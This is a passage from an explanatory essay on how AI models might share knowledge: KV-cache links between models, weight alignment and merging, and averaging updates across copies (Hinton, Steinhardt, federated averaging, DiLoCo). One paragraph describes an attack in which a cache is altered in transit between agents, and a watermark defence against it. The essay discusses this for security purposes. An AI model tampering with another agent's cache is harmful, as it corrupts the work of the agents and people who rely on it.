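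Fu and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions the caches vary in, as a rough measure of how much they can express. Linking raised the figure from 388 to 395 for the Receiver's keys and from 532 to 560 for its values, compared with 539 and 689 for the Sharer. They interpret the increase as a sign that the link enriches the Receiver's cache. Because the increase is small, the link seems to add some of the Sharer's information without replacing the Receiver's way of representing the question with the Sharer's.

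Sotala and Valpola's main example of the benefits of joining is an economist who needs some piece of physics but doesn't know it is relevant, so the economist can't ask for it and the physicist doesn't know to offer it. *Cache-to-Cache* partly solves this problem, because the fuser can draw on the Sharer's entire internal representation of the question, not just what the Sharer would have put into words. But the Sharer still has to be given the economist's question. A single well-informed model could also answer the test questions, so they don't show whether two linked specialists would find a connection that neither could have found alone.

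The results support Sotala and Valpola's view that minds have to learn what each other's signals mean. They expected both sides to do the learning over months or years, but here a separate component learned to translate and neither model changed. Each fuser works in one direction between one pair of models, so connecting ten different models in every direction would take 90 fusers. Their standard interface would need only 20 translators, one into a common format and one out of it for each model. But success with individual pairs doesn't establish that a common format would preserve enough of what each model represents.

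### Copies of one model need no translator

The translator is unnecessary when the same model runs at both ends. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes linking two agents, which are models working on parts of a task, by joining the first agent's cache to the second's cached instructions. The method renumbers the positions so that the second agent can treat everything as one continuous text. The experiments use the same model for both agents so that the signals match. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, the receiving agent can then continue as if it had read the sender's text itself.

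*KVMARK* (2026) reports that passing internal states in this way has consistently produced more accurate results than passing text in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and programming, with no additional training. It attributes the caches' compatibility to a shared architecture, but a shared architecture only guarantees that the caches have the right dimensions. If two models of the same design started from different random weights, the same values in a cache could represent different things in each model.

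This is good evidence for Sotala's claim that copies will link most easily. The copies may not have to stay identical. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that saves computation by reusing caches among models fine-tuned from the same base model. A law assistant and a medical assistant made from one base model might therefore still be able to use each other's caches, at least if fine-tuning had not made them too different.

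Sotala's argument for high bandwidth is weaker. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several systems that pass very different amounts of information. CIPHER sends averages of the number codes that stand for words, and AC sends the internal state for only the final token of a text. Interlat sends a whole sequence of states from the last layer. LatentMAS sends caches from every layer, including those a model builds while reasoning without writing words. The paper's own system, KITE, sends only one layer of the cache, the one most useful for the task. *KVMARK* describes another method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions. If agents can work together with so little information, the receiver has no use for much of what a full link carries, and a faster link would not help much.

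Some of the reported gains may also have little to do with communication. In LatentMAS, the agents both reason and communicate through internal states, so they might outperform agents using text because of how they reason. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) separates the two effects by holding the method of reasoning fixed and varying only what passes between the agents. In one control, the receiver gets a mismatched cache, a real one that belongs with something else. If the receiver does just as well with it, the content of the message can't be what helps. The paper also uses tasks in which only the sender has certain information. This is closer to the case of two minds with different experiences than *Cache-to-Cache*, where both models read the same question. It mentions a similar medical application, in which agents at different hospitals keep patient records to themselves and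 send each other compact pieces of cache. One concern with that system is how much of the records leaks out with the cache.

Links of this kind have made Sotala's worry about trust a practical one. Sotala and Valpola imagined enemies creating deliberately flawed minds to join a group and sabotage it. *KVMARK* addresses a simpler attack, in which someone alters a cache on its way from one agent to another, and proposes a fragile watermark to protect the cache's integrity. A person can't check a cache by reading it, as they could a text message, because it is a very large set of numbers. Trust between copies doesn't prevent this attack, because a loyal sender's cache can still be altered in transit.

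### Signals without a common memory

These links let models share information without merging, because none of them changes the weights of the models it connects. The receiver therefore loses what it gained from a cache when the developer clears it, as it would with a document. The developer could save the cache and load it again later, but the receiver would have to use it afresh each time. Sotala and Valpola's direct connection between brains is similar, since each mind loses access to the other's knowledge when the cable comes out.

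For some purposes that might be enough. If the law assistant and the medical assistant stayed linked permanently, a hospital might not care that neither had learned the other's field. But it would have to run both models on every question instead of a single merged one. With a thousand specialists, it would have to run all of them each time or decide in advance which to consult. Someone would then have to know which fields were relevant, and the economist's problem was not knowing that physics was relevant.

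## Swapping skills and memories as files

A link between two minds helps only while it is running, but a mind that received a skill as a file could install it once and keep it. Several writers have expected digital minds to do this routinely, much as people install apps. Whether they could depends mostly on what is in the file. Weights from one network are normally useless in a separately trained network, although researchers have recently found ways around this for some models. Any capable language model can read a file of written instructions, but many skills are hard to write down.

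### Renting a skill and installing one

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom reaches the idea of shared skills through economics. In a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", scientists gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its language faculty, and connect them to parts of other uploads. Some of these modules might need training before they could communicate. Modules that followed a common standard would be more productive because they could work with more partners, and this would create pressure to standardise. If several standards survived, some modules might specialise in translating between them.

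Uploads would then hand over more and more of their functions. They would buy arithmetic and eloquence when they needed them, and eventually let a certified "executive module" read their goals and run their lives. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on doing things themselves to people who grow their own vegetables. They might enjoy it, but over time more efficient competitors would displace them. He worries that the resulting world could be full of intelligence and wealth but contain nobody who is conscious. This could happen without any attack, because each upload would give up its functions voluntarily.

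Bostrom also says such swapping might not happen, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. Bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could then be the most efficient, and standardisation "might be almost completely unworkable". But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology.

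Renting a skill is easier than installing one. An upload that rents arithmetic sends out a sum and gets back a number, so the two sides only need to agree on how to write sums and numbers. But an installed module has to work with everything else in the buyer's mind. If the medical assistant installed legal knowledge, it would need to notice when a legal question came up during an ordinary consultation, and use what it knew about the patient to answer it.

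Sotala cites Bostrom's scenario as the extreme case of minds sharing self-contained skill modules. The condition that skills can be modularised is demanding, partly because of what the same paper means by "module". A few pages earlier, it follows the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban in defining a module as a part of a mind that specialises in processing a certain kind of information and need not occupy any particular place in the brain. By that definition, the law assistant could have a legal module that an engineer couldn't cut out and send to someone.

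Sotala partly acknowledges the problem in the closing discussion, listing the transfer of skills among the advantages that depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Designers could deliberately build an AI this way, but uploads might be harder to modify, especially if scientists still did not fully understand the brain. Sotala also mentions that a mind's behaviour might not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts. In that case, an engineer who had found all the weights that contribute to legal reasoning might still be unable to predict their effect in another mind.

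This objection is older than either paper. On a mailing list in October 2000, Samantha Atkins questioned the assumption that AIs could share what they learned fully and almost instantly. If their minds worked like neural networks, Atkins wrote, extracting knowledge from them might be no easier than extracting it from a human, because it would be entangled with other things that mattered only to that individual. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Intelligence increase*, replied that the difficulty probably lies in communication itself, so any architecture would face it. Hanson argued that primate brains plausibly evolved mainly to deal with other primates, and that if evolution under such pressure made us no better at communicating than we are, engineers should not expect to do much better soon. Hanson saw the best hope for easy sharing in symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements in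 a form close to human language.

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008 because it affected whether a single AI could pull far ahead of all the others. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would have such trouble trading what they had learned that improvements would mostly stay inside the AI that made them. In replies quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Hanson said he expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as other technologies had, which would make sharing easier.

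### A billion copies and their database

By 2014, Bostrom was applying the idea to memories as well as skills. In the *Superintelligence* entry that AI Impacts reproduces, the billion copies synchronise their databases so that each copy knows everything any of them learned during the previous hour.

A billion copies gain a billion hours of experience in an hour, or about 114,000 years. If the databases held written records, a program could easily pool them and give every copy access. But a mind that read a page every second would need almost 32 years to read what the population wrote in that hour, even if each copy wrote only one page. The copies would have to search the database instead. Each could look up what the others had learned but wouldn't already know it, so like Sotala and Valpola's economist, it might not realise there was anything to look for.

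Synchronising the copies' weights would avoid the reading. Each copy would receive one combined weight change, in a file no larger than the file for any single copy's change, and would not have to look anything up. This fits Bostrom's description much better than a database does, provided the combined change preserves what each copy learned.

Bostrom's caveat about standard formats applies to this kind of direct transfer. It is convincing for emulations of different people, whose brains are wired differently, but less so for copies of the same person. Two copies of one emulation begin with the same simulated neurons and connections, so each connection in one has an exact counterpart in the other. They share a format even if nobody understands it. This removes the format obstacle to combining what the copies learn afterward, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could do so usefully.

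The caveat can be tested on artificial networks. Nearly all current language models use the same general design, the transformer, but two transformers of the same size usually can't exchange weights. A shared design is therefore not enough of a standard, and a network with only two hidden units can show why.

### Why a shared design is not enough

Hidden units are the units between a network's input and its output. Many networks use hidden units that apply a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider the network

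*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*)

If *x* is 3, the first unit produces 3 and the second produces 0, so the output is 3. If *x* is −3, the first produces 0 and the second produces 3, and subtracting the second from the first gives −3. The network returns whatever number it receives because one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones.

The network has four weights, one going into each of its two units and one coming out of each. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the order of the calculation but not the answer. Training the network twice might produce one order the first time and the other the second.

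| Network | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 1 | Out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | *x* |
| Units swapped | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | *x* |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. Averaging combines the unit for positive numbers in one network with the unit for negative numbers in the other, so their weights cancel.

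An uneven mixture also does damage. If a fraction λ of each weight comes from the original and the rest from the swapped version, the output is (2λ − 1)²*x*. With 90% of each weight from the original, the network returns only 0.64*x*. In this example, a mind that took a small contribution from an incompatible one could lose more than a third of its output, even though both started with exactly the same skill.

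Researchers measure this damage as a loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and see how far the loss rises above what the two ends would lead them to expect. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

*L*(λ*w*ᴬ + (1 − λ)*w*ᴮ) − [λ*L*(*w*ᴬ) + (1 − λ)*L*(*w*ᴮ)]

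where *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ are the two lists of weights and *L* is the loss. In the example, suppose the loss is the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. Both original networks have a loss of 0, and the average network, which answers 0 each time, has a loss of 1. The barrier is therefore 1. When the barrier between two networks is close to zero and they perform about equally well, researchers say that they have linear mode connectivity.

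The hidden units in a layer of 1,000 can be arranged in more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders, all of which compute the same function. Training starts from random weights, so which unit does which job is largely a matter of chance. Yudkowsky had described the same problem without the mathematics. If two AIs running the same source code each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it, their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". He suggested that they might begin to understand each other by looking at the same apple at the same time, since each could then identify the concept the other had in mind.

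### Putting two networks into the same format

Some methods for aligning two networks work almost exactly as Yudkowsky suggested. Researchers show both networks the same inputs and pair up the units that respond in similar ways. They then reorder one network's units to match the other's. This doesn't change how the reordered network behaves, but it may make the average of the two networks' weights usable.

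*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) traces the straight-line test to Jonathan Frankle and colleagues in 2020. They trained copies of a network on the same images in different random orders. If the copies had shared the early part of training, there was little or no barrier between them at the end. Networks trained separately from the start usually fail the test unless someone aligns them first.

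In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of alignment methods, one of which needs no data. That method compares the weights going into and out of each unit, on the theory that units with similar weights probably do similar jobs, and looks for the pairing with the greatest total similarity. Reordering one layer changes the best pairing in the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly, improving one at a time. According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), this kind of alignment nearly eliminated the barrier between separately trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. It worked better for networks with wide layers and worse for networks with many layers.

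Transformers are harder to align because reordering is only one of the ways to change their weights without changing what they do. A transformer calculates how relevant one token is to another by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. In a miniature version with one query weight and one key weight, only their product matters, so weights of 2 and 3 work the same as weights of 6 and 1. Averaging the two pairs gives 4 and 2, whose product is 8 instead of 6. Reordering can't fix this because the pairs don't differ in order.

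Another complication is that layers pass information to each other as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position in a space with many dimensions. Rotating that space makes no difference as long as every layer uses the rotated coordinates, just as two maps can be equally accurate when only one has north at the top. But averaging a town's coordinates from those two maps would generally give the wrong location, and averaging two models that use different coordinates can fail for the same reason.

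Theus and colleagues accounted for these possibilities as well as reordering. They found straight lines with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 language models, and between separately trained vision transformers, which process images. These were the first such results for either kind of model. Their framework can also align transformers whose layers have different widths, so two models don't always have to be the same size.

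Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to much larger models. They first match weights using a method like Git Re-Basin, adapted to transformers. Then they repeatedly pick a random point on the line between the two models, run that mixture on real examples, and adjust the rotations and similar transformations to reduce the mixture's loss. These steps change each original model's weights without changing what it computes.

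Earlier methods kept one model fixed and transformed the other to fit it, but Li and Shen transform both. They prove that transforming a single model could always achieve the same alignment, though transforming both seems to make a good alignment easier to find. For a language model with 160 million weights, transforming both reduced the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

The table below shows their results for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and for a large vision transformer. The column for learned matching of one model shows results from the method of Theus and colleagues.

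| Model | No alignment | Matching weights | Learned matching, one model | Learned matching, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Large vision transformer | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

A language model's loss depends on the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. A barrier of 6.28 means the worst mixture typically assigns that token about 1/530 of the probability that the original models did. With a barrier of 0.18, it assigns about five-sixths. The unaligned mixture has effectively lost its ability to predict text, and the best alignment restores most of it. Matching weights alone hardly helps, and for the two larger Pythia models it raises the barrier slightly.

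Li and Shen also checked which transformations mattered. Removing the ones that act on the values a transformer passes between tokens raised the barrier for the 160-million-weight model from 0.18 to 0.37. Removing the ones for queries and keys made no difference in that model, although it did in vision transformers. At every point on the line, the large vision transformer correctly sorted more than 69% of test images into 1,000 categories.

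These results don't extend to every pair of transformers. The barrier for Pythia stayed low even at 6.9 billion weights, but Li and Shen found a much higher one for OLMo, another open language model of about the same size. They suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all matter. Their method also requires models with compatible architectures and compatible ways of dividing text into tokens. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. These subnetworks can be in any order too, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* develops a separate way to align these models.

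So Bostrom was right that direct transfer needs a common format, but that format can sometimes be supplied after the minds exist. Alignment does what the translating modules do in his 2004 scenario. It might not need a separate translation for every pair of minds, since some evidence suggests that a single network can align with several others at once.

### From a common format to a shared skill

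A low barrier shows that two networks can be mixed without much damage, but not that either has learned anything from the other. The Pythia models had been trained on essentially the same text, and Li and Shen tested how well a mixture predicted ordinary text that both originals could already predict. A perfect result would have been a mixture as good as the originals.

To test whether a skill transfers, someone could fine-tune one model on law and compute its weight change, τ(law). They would align that model with a second model of separate origin, convert τ(law) into the second model's format, add it to the second model's weights, and give that model a law exam. Li and Shen leave practical merging to future work. The transfer might fail because their alignment minimises the average loss on general text. Two networks could match well enough for that while the weights that matter only for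 an obscure point of contract law remained mismatched.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores this part of the 2008 debate as a clear win for Hanson. AI designs did converge on the transformer, and developers routinely build parts of one trained network into another system. Averaging two fine-tuned versions of the same image generator can also combine what they learned. In the comments, critics reply that averaging works only for networks that share starting weights and early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. One commenter proposes a harder test, in which one transformer has seen fact X but not Y, another has seen Y but not X, and someone has to give both facts to both networks.

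The critics have the better argument about weights. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge, but Yudkowsky had already said that running the same source code would not be enough, and the barriers between unaligned models support that. The alignment experiments have produced a common format for some models but have not passed the test with facts X and Y, so they have weakened Yudkowsky's point without overturning it. Models fine-tuned from one base model are much better suited to swapping because their weights correspond from the start. Synchronising models and merging specialised copies into one both depend on this correspondence.

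### Writing the skill down

Digital minds can also write down what they have learned, as people do. Developers already give AI agents skill files, typically folders of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with small programs for the agent to run. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Agents can also keep notes on their work for themselves or other agents to use later.

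Text meets Bostrom's condition without anyone aligning weights. Language models learn from human writing, so they can read what other models write even if their designs and training have little in common. This is close to what Hanson wanted from symbolic AI in 2000, although it came from the kind of network Atkins worried about. A language model's knowledge is as entangled as Atkins feared, but the model can put some of it into words.

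The experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that reading helps. Their model answered more questions correctly when given worked examples, and their averages imply that a short analysis written by another model also helped. In both cases the material was short, and the analysis was about the question the model was answering. A good skill file is harder to write because it has to help with tasks its writer has not seen.

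Written notes could also provide much of the benefit of merging in the invented law firm example. Suppose that 100 copies spend an hour reviewing one contract each and write down what they learn. Fresh copies that read these notes then review the remaining 900 contracts in 45 minutes each, halfway between the original hour and the half-hour an experienced lawyer needs. Ignoring the time spent writing and reading notes, the whole job costs $775 and takes an hour and three-quarters, compared with $550 and an hour and a half with perfect merging.

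So notes would preserve nearly all of merging's speed advantage over training one lawyer first, but only about half of its cost savings over using fresh copies throughout. If the notes conveyed everything the first hundred copies had learned, they would work as well as merging. The advantage of merging over writing notes depends on how much of a skill the copies can't put into words. A copy could explain a confusing definition in a client's contracts in one sentence, but recognising a tumour in a blurred scan, or sensing that a witness is hiding something, may depend on thousands of small cues that the expert could not list.

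For skills like these, minds can share the examples they learned from. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier for most new AI programs to start from a standard set of examples and redo the learning than to import what another AI had learned. This would become more attractive as computing got cheaper. The medical assistant could send 100,000 labelled scans to a model of a completely different design, which would then train on them. A model can also generate the examples. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that hobbyists were already using text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass on its knowledge and behaviour to versions of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. This is a form of distillation, and it works even if the two models' weights don't correspond.

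How much relearning a population of a billion minds would need depends on how many different base models it has. If all billion are copies of the same model, one can train on the examples and the rest can copy its weights. With ten base models, ten rounds of training would be enough. More training is needed if the copies have been learning separately for a long time, because replacing a copy's weights with newly trained ones would erase whatever it had learned on its own.

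Skill files don't change the receiving model's weights, so they can't erase what it has already learned, but the model has to identify when it needs a file and read it again each time. Rereading takes little compute for a single page but a lot for a large set of manuals.

Files of text are at least easier to check than files of weights. A lawyer can read a note saying a clause is void, see that the note is wrong, and delete it. If the same mistake were part of a weight change, the lawyer would probably have to discover it from the assistant's behaviour, and removing it could affect other things the assistant knew. But until somebody checks the note, it can spread as quickly as a correct one, and in Bostrom's population a billion copies could be relying on it within the hour.

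## Averaging what identical copies have learned

In 2023 Hinton argued that identical copies of a base model could pool what they learn, because they already share a format. Each copy could learn from different data, then all of them could average their weight changes and load the result. This is the easiest version of the merging claim to test, because developers already train large models in much the same way. Tests on language models have mostly gone well, but they involve at most 64 copies, while the best-known estimate of what averaging could achieve assumes a million.

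### Hinton's argument

Hinton presented the argument in a public lecture in Cambridge in May 2023. The lecture's abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), starts with the difference between digital and analog hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacturing, which lets the same network run identically on any number of them. An analog computer could use far less power if the network made use of the quirks of that computer's circuits. But in this "mortal" computation, as Hinton calls it, what the network learned would work only on that computer and would be lost when it broke.

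An old analog machine can teach a young one only by having it imitate the old one's outputs, and brains have the same limitation. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, he contrasts it with thousands of identical digital agents that look at thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

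One listener's lecture notes, headed *Hinton*, give about 100 bits for a human sentence and trillions of bits for each time the copies synchronise. The second figure is about right as a file size, since a model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits. But file size is a poor measure of how much a copy has learned. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, point out that a weight update never contains more information than the data it came from, and generally contains much less. If a copy has had one conversation of a thousand words, the other copies can't learn anything from its trillions of bits that they couldn't learn from the transcript.

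The copies could therefore pass on the same information by sending each other transcripts. Sending weight changes instead saves them the work of reading the transcripts and learning from them.

### One round of averaging

Suppose *N* copies all start with the weights *w*. Copy *i* trains on its own data for a while and ends up with the weights *w*ᵢ, so its weight change is Δᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*. It sends Δᵢ to a server, which computes

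*w*_new = *w* + (1/*N*)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)

and sends *w*_new back. Every copy replaces its own weights with these, and the next round begins.

With four copies, a weight that starts at 0.50 might end up at 0.53, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50. The average change is 0.01, so all four copies continue from 0.51. If the first copy needed the full 0.03 change to remember some fact, each copy now has a third of that change. If only one copy in a million had learned the fact, the average would contain a millionth of that copy's change.

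Averaging preserves what many copies learned but almost erases what only one learned, so the claim that every copy learns what each of the others learned is slightly misleading. Adding up the changes without dividing by *N* would preserve what only one copy learned, but a lesson that all million copies had learned would then be added a million times. Ordinary training has the same weakness, because one example in a batch of a million barely changes the weights. A network usually learns a rare fact from repeated examples.

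A long gap between rounds of averaging causes another problem, which can be seen in a model with a single weight. Let the loss on law be 4*w*² and the loss on medicine be (*w* − 1)². The best weight is 0 for law and 1 for medicine, but an error of the same size in the weight adds four times as much loss in law. One model that trains equally on both subjects will settle at 0.2, where the average of the two losses is 0.40. Two copies that average their weights after every step will settle there too. But if each copy trains on its own subject until it can't improve, one ends at 0 and the other at 1. Their average weight is 0.5, where the average loss is 0.625, and further rounds give the same result.

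Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many steps the copies take before each averaging. With a step size of 0.05, averaging every five steps takes the weight to 0.31, and averaging every 30 steps takes it to 0.49. The server has each copy's final weight but no record of how much that copy's performance depends on it.

### Steinhardt's estimate

In June 2023, Steinhardt estimated how much a large model of 2030 might learn by this method. Both of his calculations gave roughly a million copies.

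The first estimate starts from the hardware that trained the model. Steinhardt assumes people think at 380 words a minute, or about 505 tokens. GPT-3's training used enough computing to generate 900 billion tokens with the model, equal to about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. For a model in 2030, Steinhardt forecasts 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, the same machines could then run 1.8 million ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed.

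The second calculation is based on demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and Steinhardt assumes that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text. The total of 50,000 person-days per day implies about five and a half minutes each. With 20 times as many users, or roughly 250 million a day, the model would produce a million person-days of text every day. That much use is plausible, since Facebook already had two billion daily users.

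A million days is 2,738 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500 years of learning per day. The 1.5 million copies from the first calculation would give about 4,100 years. Steinhardt also says the model could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, and a million hours is 114 years.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar number of copies from an existing model. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 graphics processors. If each can generate 2,000 tokens a second and a copy needs 40, the cluster can run 1.2 million copies, each of them almost five times as fast as Steinhardt's human.

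The arithmetic is sound, but these estimates cover only running the copies, and learning needs more hardware. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so machines that can run 1.5 million copies could run only about 500,000 if they also had to learn from everything the copies did. Those copies would still accumulate about 1,400 years of experience a day. Memory may be a tighter limit. In an exchange with devrandom, the commenter jacob_cannell pointed out that copies can share one set of weights but each needs its own key-value cache. If each cache took up a terabyte, a thousand copies would need a thousand terabytes.

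The estimate also assumes that a million copies have a million different experiences, but many users ask for much the same thing, and a model would learn little from the ten-thousandth request to shorten an email. More importantly, the estimate treats a minute of a model's text as equal to a minute of a person's learning, and it assumes that the model can learn from a million streams of experience at once almost as well as from one.

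### The critical batch size

Steinhardt defends the last assumption by pointing out that developers routinely train on batches of millions. The gradient from a single example is a noisy estimate of which way the weights should move, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Beyond the critical batch size, the average is already accurate enough that further examples add little.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) found that a measurement of the noise predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The size itself varied enormously, from 20 for a network that reconstructs pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million for the task with the highest figure. It can also change a lot during training. In the simplest version of the theory, the progress made in one step is proportional to

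*B* / (*B* + *B**)

where *B* is the batch size and *B** is the critical batch size. A batch of exactly the critical size makes half as much progress as an infinitely large one. A batch ten times that size makes 91% as much, so the other nine-tenths of the examples have bought rather little.

This supports Steinhardt only if updates are very frequent. A million copies at human speed produce about 8.4 million tokens a second. If the critical batch size were 3 million tokens, the server would have to update the model about three times a second to keep batches near that size. If it instead collected gradients for an hour before taking one step, the batch would contain 30 billion tokens, 10,000 times the critical size. Each token would then contribute about a ten-thousandth of what it could have in a small batch. By that measure, the day's 2,738 years of experience would be equivalent to about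 100 days.

Each copy can avoid this waste by taking many small steps before the server averages the results. But the copies then drift apart between rounds, as in the example with law and medicine. Experiments are needed to measure how much they lose by drifting.

### How much a network learns from a conversation

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected to Hinton's argument on the grounds that a network may learn far less from each interaction than a person would. Judging by Steinhardt's own numbers for GPT-3, this seems to be a serious problem. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the computation for 900 billion runs of the model is enough to train it on about 300 billion tokens of text. Reading that much at 380 words a minute would take around 1,100 years without sleep. GPT-3 could give some information about far more subjects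 than any person can, but it often failed at simple reasoning that schoolchildren manage after a few years and much less text.

One reply is that the estimate leaves a lot of room for inefficiency. If a network learns a thousandth as much per word as a person, a million copies still gain more than two and a half years of learning each day. Each copy would have to learn only a millionth as much per word as a person before the million together learned no more in a day than one person does. This is a good reply for skills that most of the copies practise, such as explaining things clearly or noticing that a customer is annoyed. It is less convincing for rare experiences. If only three copies in a million ever deal with a certain kind of shipwreck claim, the population has three opportunities to learn from it, and averaging almost erases what those copies learned.

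When a model learns from text in its context, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the server has nothing to average unless someone first turns what the model learned into training data.

### The 2024 exchange about combining fine-tunes

devrandom's post also argued that AIs derived from one model would probably collaborate better than people, partly because developers can apply a fine-tune of one to all of them. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objected that this works only if fine-tunes can be combined, and that apparently they can't. Fine-tuning a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others. That may not matter for a few small fine-tunes, but the commenter doubted that anyone could take a million separately fine-tuned models and merge them into one of the same size that did all million tasks as well.

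Another commenter answered that fine-tunes can obviously be combined, because a fine-tune is just a gradient step on some data, and every developer who trains on more than one processor combines such steps. The processors don't have to be perfectly up to date with each other. People talk about training "an" AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, when they are combining the experience of 512 or more instances. The commenter argued that anyone who accepts that this works can only disagree about how much efficiency is lost.

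The objector then explained that a "task" meant something like predicting DNA sequences, not another batch of the same kind of text. A model with 70 billion weights trained only on a large DNA database should predict DNA better than one of the same size that also had to learn all the code on GitHub. Identical copies give up that advantage, and once they specialise, their weights are no longer identical. The reply was that this is far from obvious, and that even if DNA models and coding models can't exchange updates with each other, DNA models can still exchange them with other DNA models, and coding models with other coding models.

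Both were right about the case they had in mind. Training on many processors shows that copies can combine what they learn if they synchronise often, but it doesn't show whether copies that have spent a year on different subjects could do the same. The original claim was about AIs derived from the same model, which could describe either case.

Another comment described a limit that applies however often the copies synchronise. A model with 7 billion weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information, so once it is full, it can learn something new only by losing something old. Steinhardt's million copies would produce about 3 terabytes of text every day, so any single model would soon have to keep the general lessons and lose most of the details.

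devrandom replied that most of the particulars aren't worth keeping. If a copy searches part of a problem and finds nothing, it can report this in a few words, and no other copy needs to learn it permanently. A developer could make one fine-tune from the important discoveries, perhaps every hour, and copy it to everyone. The commenter who had defended combining fine-tunes preferred a similar arrangement. Millions of copies would go about their work and occasionally send a few kilobytes of text about something new or difficult to a central cluster. The cluster would train on these examples continuously and send out small updates, so that no copy was more than a few hours behind.

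These proposals are probably more practical than Hinton's, and they involve no merging, since only the central model learns. They also solve the problem of rare experiences, because the central model can train on an important example as many times as it needs to. But a person or program has to recognise which examples are important.

### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues at Google wanted to train a model on what people type and photograph without collecting that data from their phones. In their method, called federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains it on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the new weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to phones with more data, and then starts another round with a new selection. Doing more training on each phone before averaging reduced the number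 of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step. Including more phones in each round brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point.

McMahan and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows why identical copies matter. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images, until both were starting to overfit, which means learning their own images at the expense of digits in general. Then they mixed the two networks' weights in various proportions and measured the loss on the full training set.

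The mixtures were very bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, the half-and-half average did much better than either original. So the average contained information about digits that neither network had learned alone. This was an early and direct demonstration of Hinton's claim, although the networks had only about 200,000 weights and both copies had learned the same task.

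### DiLoCo

The same method can train a language model across several data centres with slow connections between them. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 150 million weights for 24,000 steps, then made eight copies of it. They trained the copies separately for another 64,000 steps, averaging them every 500 steps. The researchers had sorted the training text by subject and given each copy a different part, so the copies were mildly specialised.

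Plain averaging performed poorly. DiLoCo instead gives the model momentum, so that each round continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. If Δ̄ is the average of the copies' changes, the server computes

*v* ← μ*v* + Δ̄

*w* ← *w* + η(Δ̄ + μ*v*)

where *v* is the accumulated momentum, μ is the fraction of it that carries over, and η is a step size. Setting μ to 0 and η to 1 gives the plain average. With μ at 0.9, a change that recurs in every round builds up to ten times its original size, before multiplication by η, while changes that point in a different direction each time tend to cancel. The model that comes out is therefore somewhat different from the average of its copies.

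Douillard and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

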